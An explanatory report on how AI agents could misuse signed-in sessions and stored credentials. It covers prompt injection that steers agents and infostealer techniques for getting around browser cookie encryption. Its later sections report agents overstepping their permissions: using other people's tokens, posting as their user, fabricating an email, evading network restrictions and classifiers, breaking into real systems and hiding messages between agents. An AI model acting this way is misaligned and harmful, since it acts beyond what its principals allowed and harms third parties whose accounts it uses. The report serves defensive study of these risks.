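# Whether an AI agent can hijack a signed-in session, and how sessions can be bound to a device

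## What a signed-in session is and three ways to misuse one

A session is the period after login in which a website treats requests as the user's without asking for proof of identity again. Nearly every site with accounts relies on sessions, which let a user log in once and then read mail, edit files or pay bills for hours or weeks. Session hijacking means using a session beyond what the user allowed. Since before AI agents existed, criminals have used malware to copy open sessions in bulk and sell them. Programs built on language models now work inside people's browsers and on their computers, alongside those sessions, which raises the question of whether such a program could hijack one and what would stop it.

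### From login to cookie

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, doesn't link one request to the next, so without sessions a site would need the password again at every click. According to NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, people who must constantly present credentials tend to find workarounds, which defeats the purpose of asking for them. So the site checks the password once and gives the browser something to send with later requests as proof.

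When a user logs in to a bank's website, for example, the bank checks their name and password, then asks for a second proof of identity, called a second factor, such as a one-time code or a touch on a hardware key. The second factor protects the account against someone who has learned the password, but sites usually ask for it only at login. After the user supplies it, the bank's server generates a long random value called a session cookie, records that it belongs to this user, and sends it to the browser. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to the bank. The server uses the cookie to identify the user and does what the request asks, without checking the password or second factor again.

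*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a draft revision of the cookie standard, illustrates the exchange with a session identifier of sixteen hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits, the minimum length NIST sets for a session secret. An attacker who tried a million values a second would need more than half a million years to try all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19), so guessing one user's cookie is not a realistic attack. An attacker has to obtain the cookie or trigger an action by something that can already use it.

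The session lasts until the user logs out or a timer runs out. NIST describes an overall timer that starts at login and an inactivity timer that restarts whenever there is activity in the session. Bingler and colleagues suggest a lifetime of two weeks for a typical session identifier.

### Why holding the cookie is enough

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, like a concert ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that any party in possession can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt were writing about tokens for programs, but an ordinary session cookie also fits their definition.

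The cookie shows that somebody proved their identity earlier, but not who is sending the request now. NIST therefore says that cookies "are not authenticators" and are suitable only as short-term secrets.

A site can use one setting to keep a cookie off unencrypted connections and another to hide it from scripts in web pages. It can also encrypt and sign the cookie's contents, but as Bingler and colleagues point out, this does not stop an attacker from moving the whole cookie to a different browser, because the attacker can send it without reading it. These measures also do little against other software on the same computer. According to *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a working draft from W3C, the consortium that standardises the web, browsers on common operating systems generally cannot store such data safely against a program with the same privileges as the browser. The draft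 proposes proof of possession, in which the browser signs a message with a private key held on the device to show that it has the key without revealing it.

### Logging in through another service

Many sites let another service log their users in. That service is called the identity provider, and the site that accepts the login is called the relying party. For example, if a code host lets users sign in with a webmail account, the code host is the relying party and the webmail company is the identity provider. An employer's login system can also be an identity provider.

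The OAuth standard lets a program obtain limited access to an account without learning the user's password. The user approves the request, an authorization server issues an access token, and the program presents that token to the service that holds the data. A second standard, OpenID Connect (OIDC), adds an ID token to OAuth. The ID token is a signed statement of who logged in and how, which OAuth alone does not provide.

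*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes the sign-in sequence. The relying party sends a request to the identity provider, which authenticates the user and obtains the user's authorization. The provider returns an ID token and usually an access token, which the relying party can use to request more facts about the user, such as basic profile information. The relying party then starts its own session, which in a browser normally has its own cookie.

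The user now has two sessions, and ending one does not end the other. NIST explains that when the relying party's session expires, the identity provider may use its own live session to vouch for the user again without a new login. W3C observes that most identity providers don't ask for a password if the user is already signed in. An open session at an identity provider is therefore more useful to an attacker than one at a newspaper, because the attacker can use it to open others. Access tokens may also stay valid long after the user has left, within limits set by the issuer, and NIST forbids relying parties to treat a token alone as evidence that the user is present.

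### One laptop and an agent with permission

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a shell, a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a generative model plus software that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions", and adds that people can deploy agents with little or no human oversight.

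For example, a laptop's owner might be signed in to webmail, a code host and a bank while an AI agent runs on the same machine. The owner asks the agent to download last year's bank statements for a tax return. The agent opens the bank's site in the owner's browser, finds the page and clicks. The browser automatically attaches the session cookie, and the bank sends the statements.

An agent that uses a signed-in session with the user's permission has not hijacked it, and companies sell agents for this purpose. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, for example, is a browser extension that lets the model click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI offers something similar in its Atlas browser, where the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user is watching.

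Using a session is hijacking if it goes beyond the owner's permission, regardless of intent. If the owner asked for statements and the agent also changed the postal address on the account, that is hijacking, whether the agent followed a criminal's instructions or misread the page. Some cases will be hard to judge because people give vague permissions. "Sort out my bills", for example, may or may not include paying them. The bank can't settle such cases, because the owner gave the permission to the agent and the request the bank receives doesn't include it.

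### The three routes

Suppose instead that the owner never asked for the statements, but the bank's server still receives a valid request for them. The example uses statements rather than a transfer because a bank may demand fresh proof of identity before it moves money. The request could have arisen in three ways, set out here beside the authorised one.

| | Who acts | From which device | What reaches the bank's server | Does the credential leave the laptop? |
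|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | The agent, at the owner's request | The laptop | A valid cookie from the usual browser and network address | No |
| Copied credential | Whoever received the copy, a person or a program | Another machine | A valid cookie, usually from an unfamiliar address and often from a different browser | Yes |
| Use on the machine | A program on the laptop, possibly the agent | The laptop | A valid cookie from the usual address, and usually from the usual browser | No |
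| Steered agent | The agent, following someone else's text | The laptop | The same as in authorised use | No |

A session credential is copied when something on the laptop reads the cookie and sends it elsewhere. MITRE's *Web Session Cookie*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how the attacker then loads the cookie into a browser or an automated client and enters the site as the victim. This may get past a second factor, since the session has already passed that check. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords, cookies and tokens and sends them away, have traditionally done the copying. An agent with a shell and a network connection could in principle do the same.

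Removing the malware also doesn't stop the theft. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, written when the company was first building a defence, notes that stolen cookies keep working after antivirus software has removed the malware. Deleting the cookie from the laptop does not help either, as long as the server still accepts its value. The bank's best chance is to notice that the session has moved to a new address or browser. NIST permits but does not require sites to watch for such signs, and tells them to respond if they suspect fraud. The same signs may also appear when the owner takes the laptop on a train.

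In use on the machine, the cookie stays where it is. A program on the laptop sends requests through the open session, and the bank receives them from a device it already knows. MITRE's *Browser Session Hijacking* gives the example of an attacker who injects software into the browser, inherits the user's cookies and sessions, and moves from there into a company's internal network. The attacker can also work from a distant computer and route traffic through the victim's browser, so "on the machine" refers to where the requests come from. Each request counts as activity, so a program that keeps sending them can stop the session from timing out until it reaches its overall limit.

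A key stored on the device does not prevent this kind of misuse. W3C acknowledges this limit in its draft, since any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from the key while the attacker is on the device. The key does force the attacker to act locally, and both W3C and Google argue that this makes attackers easier to detect and remove. That seems right for malware, but it is less reassuring for an agent that the owner installed on purpose and expects to find at work in the browser.

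Which of these two routes applies depends on where the agent's tools run. If an agent on the laptop reads the cookie and uses it in a script on the same laptop, the session is being used on the machine, even though the script has made a copy of the cookie. If the tools run on a company's servers and the cookie goes there, the credential has left the device, and the bank receives a copied credential.

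An attacker can misuse a session through a steered agent without malware or a stolen cookie, because the owner has already let the agent in. The attacker supplies text that turns the agent against the owner, such as a sentence in an email or a comment on the code host. Placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction is called prompt injection. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls it "agent hijacking", which is easily confused with session hijacking. Agent hijacking means taking over what the agent is trying to do, and it is one way to hijack a session. A notice in OpenAI's Atlas browser, quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), warns users that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites".

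In an older version of this attack, described by Bingler and colleagues, a hostile web page makes a browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches that site's cookies, even though the page has never seen them, so the attacker's request carries the user's authority. Sites now defend against this chiefly by checking whether a request began on their own pages. That check doesn't stop a steered agent, because the agent opens the bank's real page and presses the button there.

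### Able, willing, or made to

People who ask whether an AI agent can hijack a session may want to know whether it has the access and skill to do so, whether it would do so unasked during an ordinary task, or whether an outsider could make it do so.

NIST makes a similar distinction among the risks specific to agents. It puts attacks through hostile data, and models with a planted backdoor, in separate categories from uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, for instance because they pursue a goal that nobody intended. NIST does not list ability as a category, but the other two questions assume that the agent has it.

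Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Assessing ability means checking what the agent's account and tools can reach on the laptop, and whether the model is competent enough to use that access. Assessing unprompted behaviour means watching agents do normal tasks, preferably many of them, and seeing what they do with a credential they come across. Assessing whether an outsider can steer the agent takes adversarial testing, though a failure to find a successful attack may only mean that the testers were not good enough. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

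The answers can differ for the same agent. Suppose the laptop's owner confines the agent to the webmail tab. It can no longer read the bank's cookie or open the bank's site, so it cannot misuse the bank session directly, whatever its inclinations and whoever is talking to it. But it can still read the owner's email, and banks and other sites may send login codes by email. One of the tasks NIST used to test hijacked agents was to send a two-factor code to an untrusted recipient.

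## What an agent running on the user's machine can reach

An agent confined to one browser tab can reach little, but owners often give agents far more access. A coding agent usually runs as an ordinary program under the owner's account. On a desktop computer, such a program can generally reach whatever the owner's browser can, including the cookies that keep the owner signed in.

### Programs with the user's rights

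Windows, macOS and Linux attach most permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs. When a user starts a program, it receives the user's rights and can open most of the user's files without further permission. Backup tools and text editors depend on this. The browser stores its cookies under the same account because it has to read them whenever it contacts a site. Unless the cookies have extra protection, any other program the user starts can read them.

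Rubery (2025), a Google engineer, asked W3C's design reviewers to look at a plan for binding sessions to devices. In the request, he wrote that on desktop systems "local malware can generally access anything that the browser itself can". An agent that the owner installs gets the same rights as malware that the owner installs by mistake.

Phones are stricter than desktops because Android and iOS attach permissions to each app. Android runs each app under its own user ID, so it separates apps much as a desktop system separates user accounts. iOS confines each app to its own container of files. A browser on a phone can therefore keep its cookies where other apps can't read them, unless an attacker has broken the system's defences. Desktop systems can't easily adopt the same rule, because decades of software rely on opening other programs' files. Even on a phone, the rule protects the cookie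 better than the open session. For example, an Android app with the accessibility permission can read the screen and press buttons inside other apps.

Google no longer claims that software alone can protect login cookies on desktops. In April 2026, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) wrote in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that capable malware can read both the files and the memory where browsers keep these cookies. They concluded that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. They had a reason to stress the weakness of software, because they were launching a defence that relies on a key held in hardware. But Google had by then spent about two years on software protections for Chrome's cookies, and attackers had found ways around them.

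### Four kinds of agent

A language model can only request an action, such as opening a file. The surrounding software carries out the request with whatever tools and permissions it has, so two agents built on the same model can have very different access to the same laptop.

| Kind of agent | Can it read the credential? | Can it use the session without reading the credential? | What the user must have granted |
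|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a shell | Often, because its commands run with the user's rights; a sandbox or the browser's encryption may prevent it | Yes, if it can connect to the signed-in browser | Permission to run commands, one by one or in advance; a further permission to connect to the browser |
| Desktop agent with mouse and keyboard | Not from an ordinary web page on the screen; possibly, if it can also operate a terminal | Yes, by clicking and typing in the signed-in browser | Permission to see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard |
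| Agentic browser or extension | The browser itself can, and so can an extension with permission to read cookies; the model normally receives only the page | Yes, because the browser attaches the cookie to each request | Installation, and access to the site or to all sites |
| Agent in a hosted remote browser | Not the laptop's cookies; possibly those of sessions opened in the remote browser | Yes, but only for sessions in the remote browser | A login in the remote browser, or a session copied into it |

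A coding agent has the widest reach of the four, because it can use a shell to start almost any program that the user could. Its limits come mostly from the software around the model. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user's approval for any command that no existing rule covers. Commands can run without that approval inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach.

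Both controls depend on the owner. A prompt helps only if the owner understands the command and hasn't got used to clicking yes. A sandbox protects the browser's files only as far as its settings block access to them. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic added an option that lets sandboxed commands on Linux run programs such as Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, and warned that those commands can then get around the sandbox's file protections (Anthropic, 2026).

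A single product can belong to several rows of the table. Anthropic lists computer use (control of the mouse and keyboard) among the features of Claude Code's desktop application. The same application can also give Claude Code the tools of the Claude in Chrome extension, and since November 2026 those tools have followed the policy that an organisation sets for the extension. The owner may not realise how much access these features give when combined. In *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* (2026), a hostile account by one user, That Privacy Guy complains that Anthropic's desktop application installed the link to the browser without asking him. He is right that an agent with such a link could read an open bank page as the account's owner.

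A hosted browser protects the laptop's sessions best, because it runs on another computer. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, include a built-in Chromium. But if the owner logs in to the bank there, the bank's cookie is on a machine that someone else operates, and the owner has to trust that operator.

Encrypting the cookie helps against the coding agent and malware, which could otherwise read it from storage. It does not restrict an agent that already works inside the signed-in browser.

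### What protects the cookies, and what has got past it

Desktop operating systems include key stores, such as the Mac's Keychain, which hold passwords and encryption keys in encrypted form. A key store protects these secrets well against someone who steals the disk or logs in under a different account. It protects them against another program in the same account only if it checks which program is requesting them. The Keychain can make that check and require the user's password when an unexpected program requests a secret. The standard Windows encryption service will, by default, decrypt data for any program running as the same user, so for years infostealers on Windows could use it to decrypt Chrome's cookies.

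Google responded in 2024 by introducing App-Bound Encryption, which ties the encrypted data to Chrome so that other programs should be unable to decrypt it. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported that Google then saw a substantial reduction in this type of account hijacking, but he gave no figures.

Chrome still has to decrypt its own cookies to send them, so App-Bound Encryption depends on telling Chrome apart from a program that imitates it or has got inside it. Malware developers have kept trying to defeat that check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026) describes an infostealer that the security company Ontinue analysed in May 2026. The malware got past App-Bound Encryption in Chrome and several related browsers, including Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet. Victims had searched for Claude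 Code, clicked an advertisement and followed the instructions on a fake installation page. Ontinue concluded that the developers had built the sample within 60 days of a Chrome release in January, which suggests that they track Chrome's changes and adapt quickly.

App-Bound Encryption may do more against a careless agent than against a professional thief. An agent that opens Chrome's cookie store while searching a disk will find encrypted values that a site won't accept. To use the cookies, it would have to defeat the encryption, which is hard to do by accident.

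After Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, some attackers switched to remote debugging, a feature that lets a developer's tool inspect and control a running browser. Harris wrote that Google had seen a rise in its use for extracting cookies. In response, since version 136 in 2025, Chrome has ignored the command-line settings that turn on remote debugging for the default profile, where most people keep their everyday sessions. The change applies on Windows, macOS and Linux. Developers can still debug Chrome with a separate set of browser data, which has its own encryption key, so a tool connected there doesn't get the everyday cookies. But if a developer signs in to webmail there, the tool can reach that session. The change also doesn't prevent other ways of defeating the encryption, such as the one the 2026 infostealer used.

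Developers who use coding agents have a legitimate reason to want the access Google had just restricted. They may want an agent to investigate a fault that appears only after login, and a fresh browser isn't signed in. Google's debugging tools for agents still start a new copy of Chrome by default, but since Chrome 144 an agent can connect to the browser the user already has open. According to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, the user must first turn on remote debugging in Chrome and set up the agent's tools to connect. Each time the agent tries to connect, the user must click Allow in a dialog.

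A permission dialog is an improvement on a connection that the owner never sees. The dialog pictured in Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* asks permission to start a debugging session, without specifying a site or action. A developer who clicks Allow so that an agent can test a web shop may also have webmail and a bank open, and the click doesn't limit the agent to the shop. Because attackers had used remote debugging to take cookies, it is safest to assume that the click lets the agent read credentials as well as use sessions. The dialog is also a weaker barrier against a desktop agent, which may be able to click Allow itself.

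The owner can avoid much of this by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no valuable logins in it.

### The agent's own sign-in

Coding agents also have their own credentials. When the owner logs in to Claude Code with a Claude account, the program stores an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. According to *Authentication*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the program keeps both tokens in the Keychain on a Mac. On Linux and Windows, it keeps them in a file whose permissions block access from other users' accounts.

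In July 2026 the security company Silverfort published *Skipping the lock*, which reports that any program running under the user's account on a Mac could read Claude Code's stored tokens without a password prompt, because the way Claude Code created its Keychain entry made the per-program check ineffective. The researchers copied the tokens to a second Mac and could act as the user there. The entry also held tokens for any outside services the user had connected to the agent, such as a code host or a company's document system. The researchers tested only version 2.1.185 but thought it very likely that other versions behaved the same way.

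Silverfort called this a design flaw rather than a vulnerability because an attacker must already have a program running as the user. Its best evidence that Anthropic could have done better was Anthropic's own Claude desktop application, which, on the same Mac, protects its tokens with a key that other programs can't get unless the user enters a password.

Anthropic closed Silverfort's report 19 minutes after receiving it on 25 June. According to Silverfort, the company answered that it fully trusts programs running as the same user, so a lock between them would add no meaningful boundary. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) explains the reasoning: malicious code in the account could wait until Claude Code used the token, or capture the password the user typed into a prompt. Anthropic later read Silverfort's draft and reported no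 factual errors. By 24 July it was tracking a tighter lock as a worthwhile improvement, though it still did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

Anthropic's argument holds for malware that stays on the machine and waits. It is weaker for an infostealer that runs once, takes what it can and exits, which Expert Insights points out a Keychain prompt would stop. The prompt would also help if another company's coding agent tried to read Claude's tokens during an ordinary task, because the owner would see an unexpected password request and could refuse it. That alone seems to make the prompt worth having, even if persistent malware could get around it.

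Silverfort's account gives no date for the tighter lock. Later, on 4 November 2026, Anthropic added the expiry date of a stored sign-in to Claude Code's status report. In one mode of use, it also added a warning that starts ten days before the sign-in expires. A stolen sign-in of this kind eventually expires, but a thief could still have plenty of time to use it.

Companies can also run a gateway, which is their own server between Claude Code and the model. Developers then sign in through the company's login system, their sessions last about an hour, and the company's main key never reaches their laptops. Silverfort set up a gateway and repeated the theft. The stolen credential could keep obtaining new one-hour sessions until the company disabled the user's account. The attacker had to reach the gateway from inside the private network, but malware on an employee's laptop may already be inside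 it.

Claude Code stores tokens in a common way, though it has attracted the most public argument. A researcher at Netwrix, a security vendor, examined 14 popular AI tools on the three desktop operating systems and found most of the credentials in unencrypted files. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes a later check of Claude Code on Linux, which found readable access tokens for connected services in its credentials file. Silverfort argues that such a file is at least a familiar thing for security software to monitor. Anthropic has also rejected other complaints about stored tokens. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Mitiga sent it findings about connected services in April 2026 and was told two days later that they were out of scope, in effect because the user had already consented.

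Criminals began collecting these credentials in 2026. In February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, the security company Hudson Rock found malware that had stolen files from OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine. The malware was searching for valuable files in general, not OpenClaw in particular, and it picked up an access token and the private key that identified the user's device. Because the key was in an ordinary file, a thief could copy it like any other credential. Keeping the key inside a security chip is meant to prevent this.

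By October, some infostealers were deliberately collecting AI credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reports that Symantec had found new versions of an infostealer that look for the stored credentials of Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants. Earlier versions had ignored AI tools. A week later, Check Point described what appears to be the same malware under the name Aokigahara, with a component devoted to AI sessions. Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* notes that Check Point couldn't confirm that anyone had resold or reused the stolen AI credentials. A second infostealer, WardenStealer, also takes credentials from Claude Code and Codex. RBC-Ukraine's *Пароль больше не нужен* repeats a figure from the security company SpyCloud of more than 130,000 WardenStealer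 infections since August 2026, but many of the infected machines may have had no AI tools on them.

### One leaked file of stolen sessions

Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes in more detail what infostealers steal. Okta, which sells login services to companies, analysed a batch of stolen data that appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away such batches to attract paying subscribers. The 7-gigabyte batch held one folder for each of 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched the browser cookies for login tokens from companies that offer AI services, then checked how many had not passed their expiry date when the batch came out.

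| Company | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta counted encrypted tokens separately and found 2,937 used for logins, most of them set by OpenAI. It also found 24 API keys that still worked, which programs use as credentials to call a service.

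About 7% of the machines held an Anthropic token, but this figure doesn't measure the share of Claude's users that thieves have reached, because every machine in the batch was infected and a seller chose what to give away, perhaps keeping the more valuable data for customers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Okta's summary of the research from September, cautions that the counts describe this batch and not the popularity of each service. Okta also concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That is true only if Google's tokens count as AI-related, and those tokens open a person's whole Google account, including mail, even if the person has never used Google's AI.

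The 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens are best read as an upper limit on how many of the 561 a thief could have used that day, because a site can cancel a session before its expiry date and Okta doesn't report trying the session tokens. Okta adds that a stolen token might fail because a company may watch for such leaks and lock the affected accounts, or accept connections only from its own network addresses. But Okta also notes that criminals can route their traffic so that a change of location doesn't stand out, which weakens one of the main warning signs sites look for.

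The batch is good evidence that thieves routinely copy AI sessions in quantity. It can't show how often they take the sign-ins that coding agents store, because the table's figures come from browser cookies, or whether AI agents copy credentials, because malware did all the copying in this batch.

Anthropic has separately confirmed that thieves use stolen Claude sessions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that the company wrote to affected customers in late August 2026 and blamed ordinary infostealer malware on their machines, not a breach of its own systems. According to Clubic's *Sur Telegram, des logs d'infostealers exposent des sessions d'IA*, some victims could have noticed the theft when their usage allowance ran out while they weren't using Claude. Anthropic signed the victims out, removed their stored payment cards and refunded the unauthorised charges. It also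 told them to remove the malware before saving a card again, because signing out ends the stolen sessions but doesn't stop the malware from copying the next one.

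## What AI agents have done with credentials they found

AI agents have used credentials that nobody gave them, sometimes during routine work for a user who hadn't asked them to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such cases among their own models. No agent in these cases took over a live browser session unasked. The agents mostly used tokens and other credentials made for programs, not session cookies.

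The agent's instructions affect what we can learn from each case. Some agents picked up a token while writing code or looking for a data file, so their behaviour is evidence of what an agent may do unprompted. Others were told to break into a computer as part of a security test, which is better evidence of what an agent could do for a criminal.

### Tokens picked up during ordinary work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's tests and known faults. Before releasing the model in February 2026, Anthropic gave staff several late versions and asked them to report concerning or surprising behaviour. Staff reported hundreds of observations, including two cases in which the model "acted irresponsibly in acquiring authentication tokens".

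In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request, a proposal to change shared code, on the code host GitHub. The model wasn't signed in to GitHub and could have asked the user to sign in. Instead, it searched, found a GitHub personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. These tokens let programs act on GitHub in the name of the person who created them. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that this one belonged to a different user.

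GitHub treats a request with such a token as coming from the token's owner, so the pull request could appear to have been made by someone who had no part in the task. The model took a credential from where its owner had left it and used it for something the owner hadn't approved, although no criminal was involved and the result may have been harmless.

In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running. It then used the token to post its question to a Slack bot in a public channel from its user's account.

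The Slack case is harder to judge. The token gave access to the account of the person the model was working for, and the model had broad permissions on that computer by design. A user might reasonably regard asking a bot a question as part of the job. But letting the agent use the computer did not by itself give it permission to speak for the user at work. The message appeared in public under the user's name, and colleagues had no obvious way to know that the user hadn't written it.

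Anthropic also describes a case in which the model ignored a warning, though no credential was involved. The model used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required a setting whose name warned that anyone who used it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. One case can't show how often a model ignores such warnings, but it suggests that a "do not use" note beside a stored token would be poor protection.

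OpenAI found similar behaviour in May 2026, in training runs unrelated to hacking. It described this that August in a technical report on a later break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. On 13 May, an agent needed a protein database file to finish its task. It searched the internet, which it had permission to use, but didn't find the file. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and tried to find the file there with a user token that was already exposed on the public internet.

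On 26 May, agents in unrelated research found six more exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used them to create a repository on the site, where one agent set up a small web application that could relay traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later break-in. Anyone could have found these tokens, so the agents didn't steal them the way malware steals a cookie, but exposing a token by mistake doesn't give others permission to use it.

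In several of these cases, the agent wasn't signed in, lacked a search tool, or couldn't get a file, and a credential within reach provided a way around the problem. If a user withholds a login to keep an agent out of an account, the agent may therefore look for another way in. Withholding a login works better if the agent can't reach any other usable credential.

Training may also encourage agents to use credentials they find. Developers commonly reward a model for completing tasks, so a run that succeeds with a found token could teach the model to use one again. The research model that later drove most of the Hugging Face incident had trained during the weeks when OpenAI's agents had unintended internet access. That timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

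### How often agents do this

Staff reports show that incidents happened but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. Anthropic therefore had another model check a sample of about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code inside the company, where staff used it largely for normal engineering. Anthropic reports "occasional incidents", including more aggressive acquisition of tokens, but gives no count. If incidents were spread evenly, about nine occurred outside the sample for each one inside it.

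Anthropic also built a test in which the agent used a simulated computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The testers made the intended solution impossible but left an obviously improper shortcut available. In some versions, the agent could get past a login page by taking credentials without asking the user. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take such shortcuts.

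The model was more likely to improvise in other ways. When a task told it to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes made up the email and sent it. Anthropic found that such behaviour continued even when the model's instructions discouraged it. Instructions did help in coding work, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly. An instruction alone therefore looks like weak protection against an agent that clicks and types in a signed-in browser, although this result concerns workarounds in general, not credentials in particular.

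Anthropic did publish a rate for a later model, Opus 5. While monitoring the model inside the company, it found occasional attempts to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that check a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content), and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

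A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If incidents occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9999^200) of including at least one. The true share of affected tasks is probably lower, because incidents are likely to cluster in tasks where the agent gets stuck. The rate for incidents involving credentials should be lower still, because the published figure covers several kinds of misconduct. But the figure includes only what the monitor caught, and even a small rate produces many incidents when millions of people use a model.

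Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released that September, as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. The company's tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The impossible tasks are useful because they recreate the conditions in which earlier models went looking for tokens. The comparison comes from the company that sells the model, though outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, also tested it before release.

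Results from simulated tests need some caution because Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't mention this, and Anthropic estimates that this awareness modestly reduced its bad behaviour in tests. The staff reports are more valuable than their small number suggests because they involved real work and real tokens.

### Agents told to break in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the test computers off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking. The models also lacked the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI's products have.

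The agents nevertheless reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site, then posted the credentials on a message board the agents had improvised, where agents in later tests could use them.

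Over the next three days, agents used some of the exposed user credentials, together with security flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further inside. They obtained credentials for the production systems that run the company's live service and shared at least one of those credentials on the same board. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The user credentials let the agents start from accounts the site already trusted, but the agents also needed the flaws to do all this.

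On 5 July, after the agents' activity disabled an internal service for distributing software packages, OpenAI tried to cut them off by taking the service offline and revoking their credentials. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and by 10 July an agent had found the 14 new credentials. OpenAI could revoke credentials for its own systems, but not those belonging to Hugging Face's users.

One of the credentials that the agents misused came from OpenAI, which had given them a shared login to the package service so that they could install software. OpenAI found that from May, agents also used that login to leave each other messages. This required no security flaw, because the service was receiving valid requests from an authorized client. The bank in the earlier example faces much the same problem when an agent oversteps its permission.

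OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions, though they had received their normal safety training.

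Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review doesn't establish how many of the other runs offered a real credential to misuse, so this figure is not the rate at which an agent misuses a credential it comes across.

Credentials were one weakness among several in these incidents, alongside services that required no login. In the four runs against the same organisation, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials for applications and infrastructure and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from a page the company had left exposed.

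Mythos 5 came closest to doing what an infostealer does. It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model then used them from elsewhere to reach more of the company's systems. No person chose the victim, but the model had instructions to attack something, and the credentials were not browser cookies.

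The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs but carried on; in two, it first decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers these differences consistent with improvement in newer models but cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

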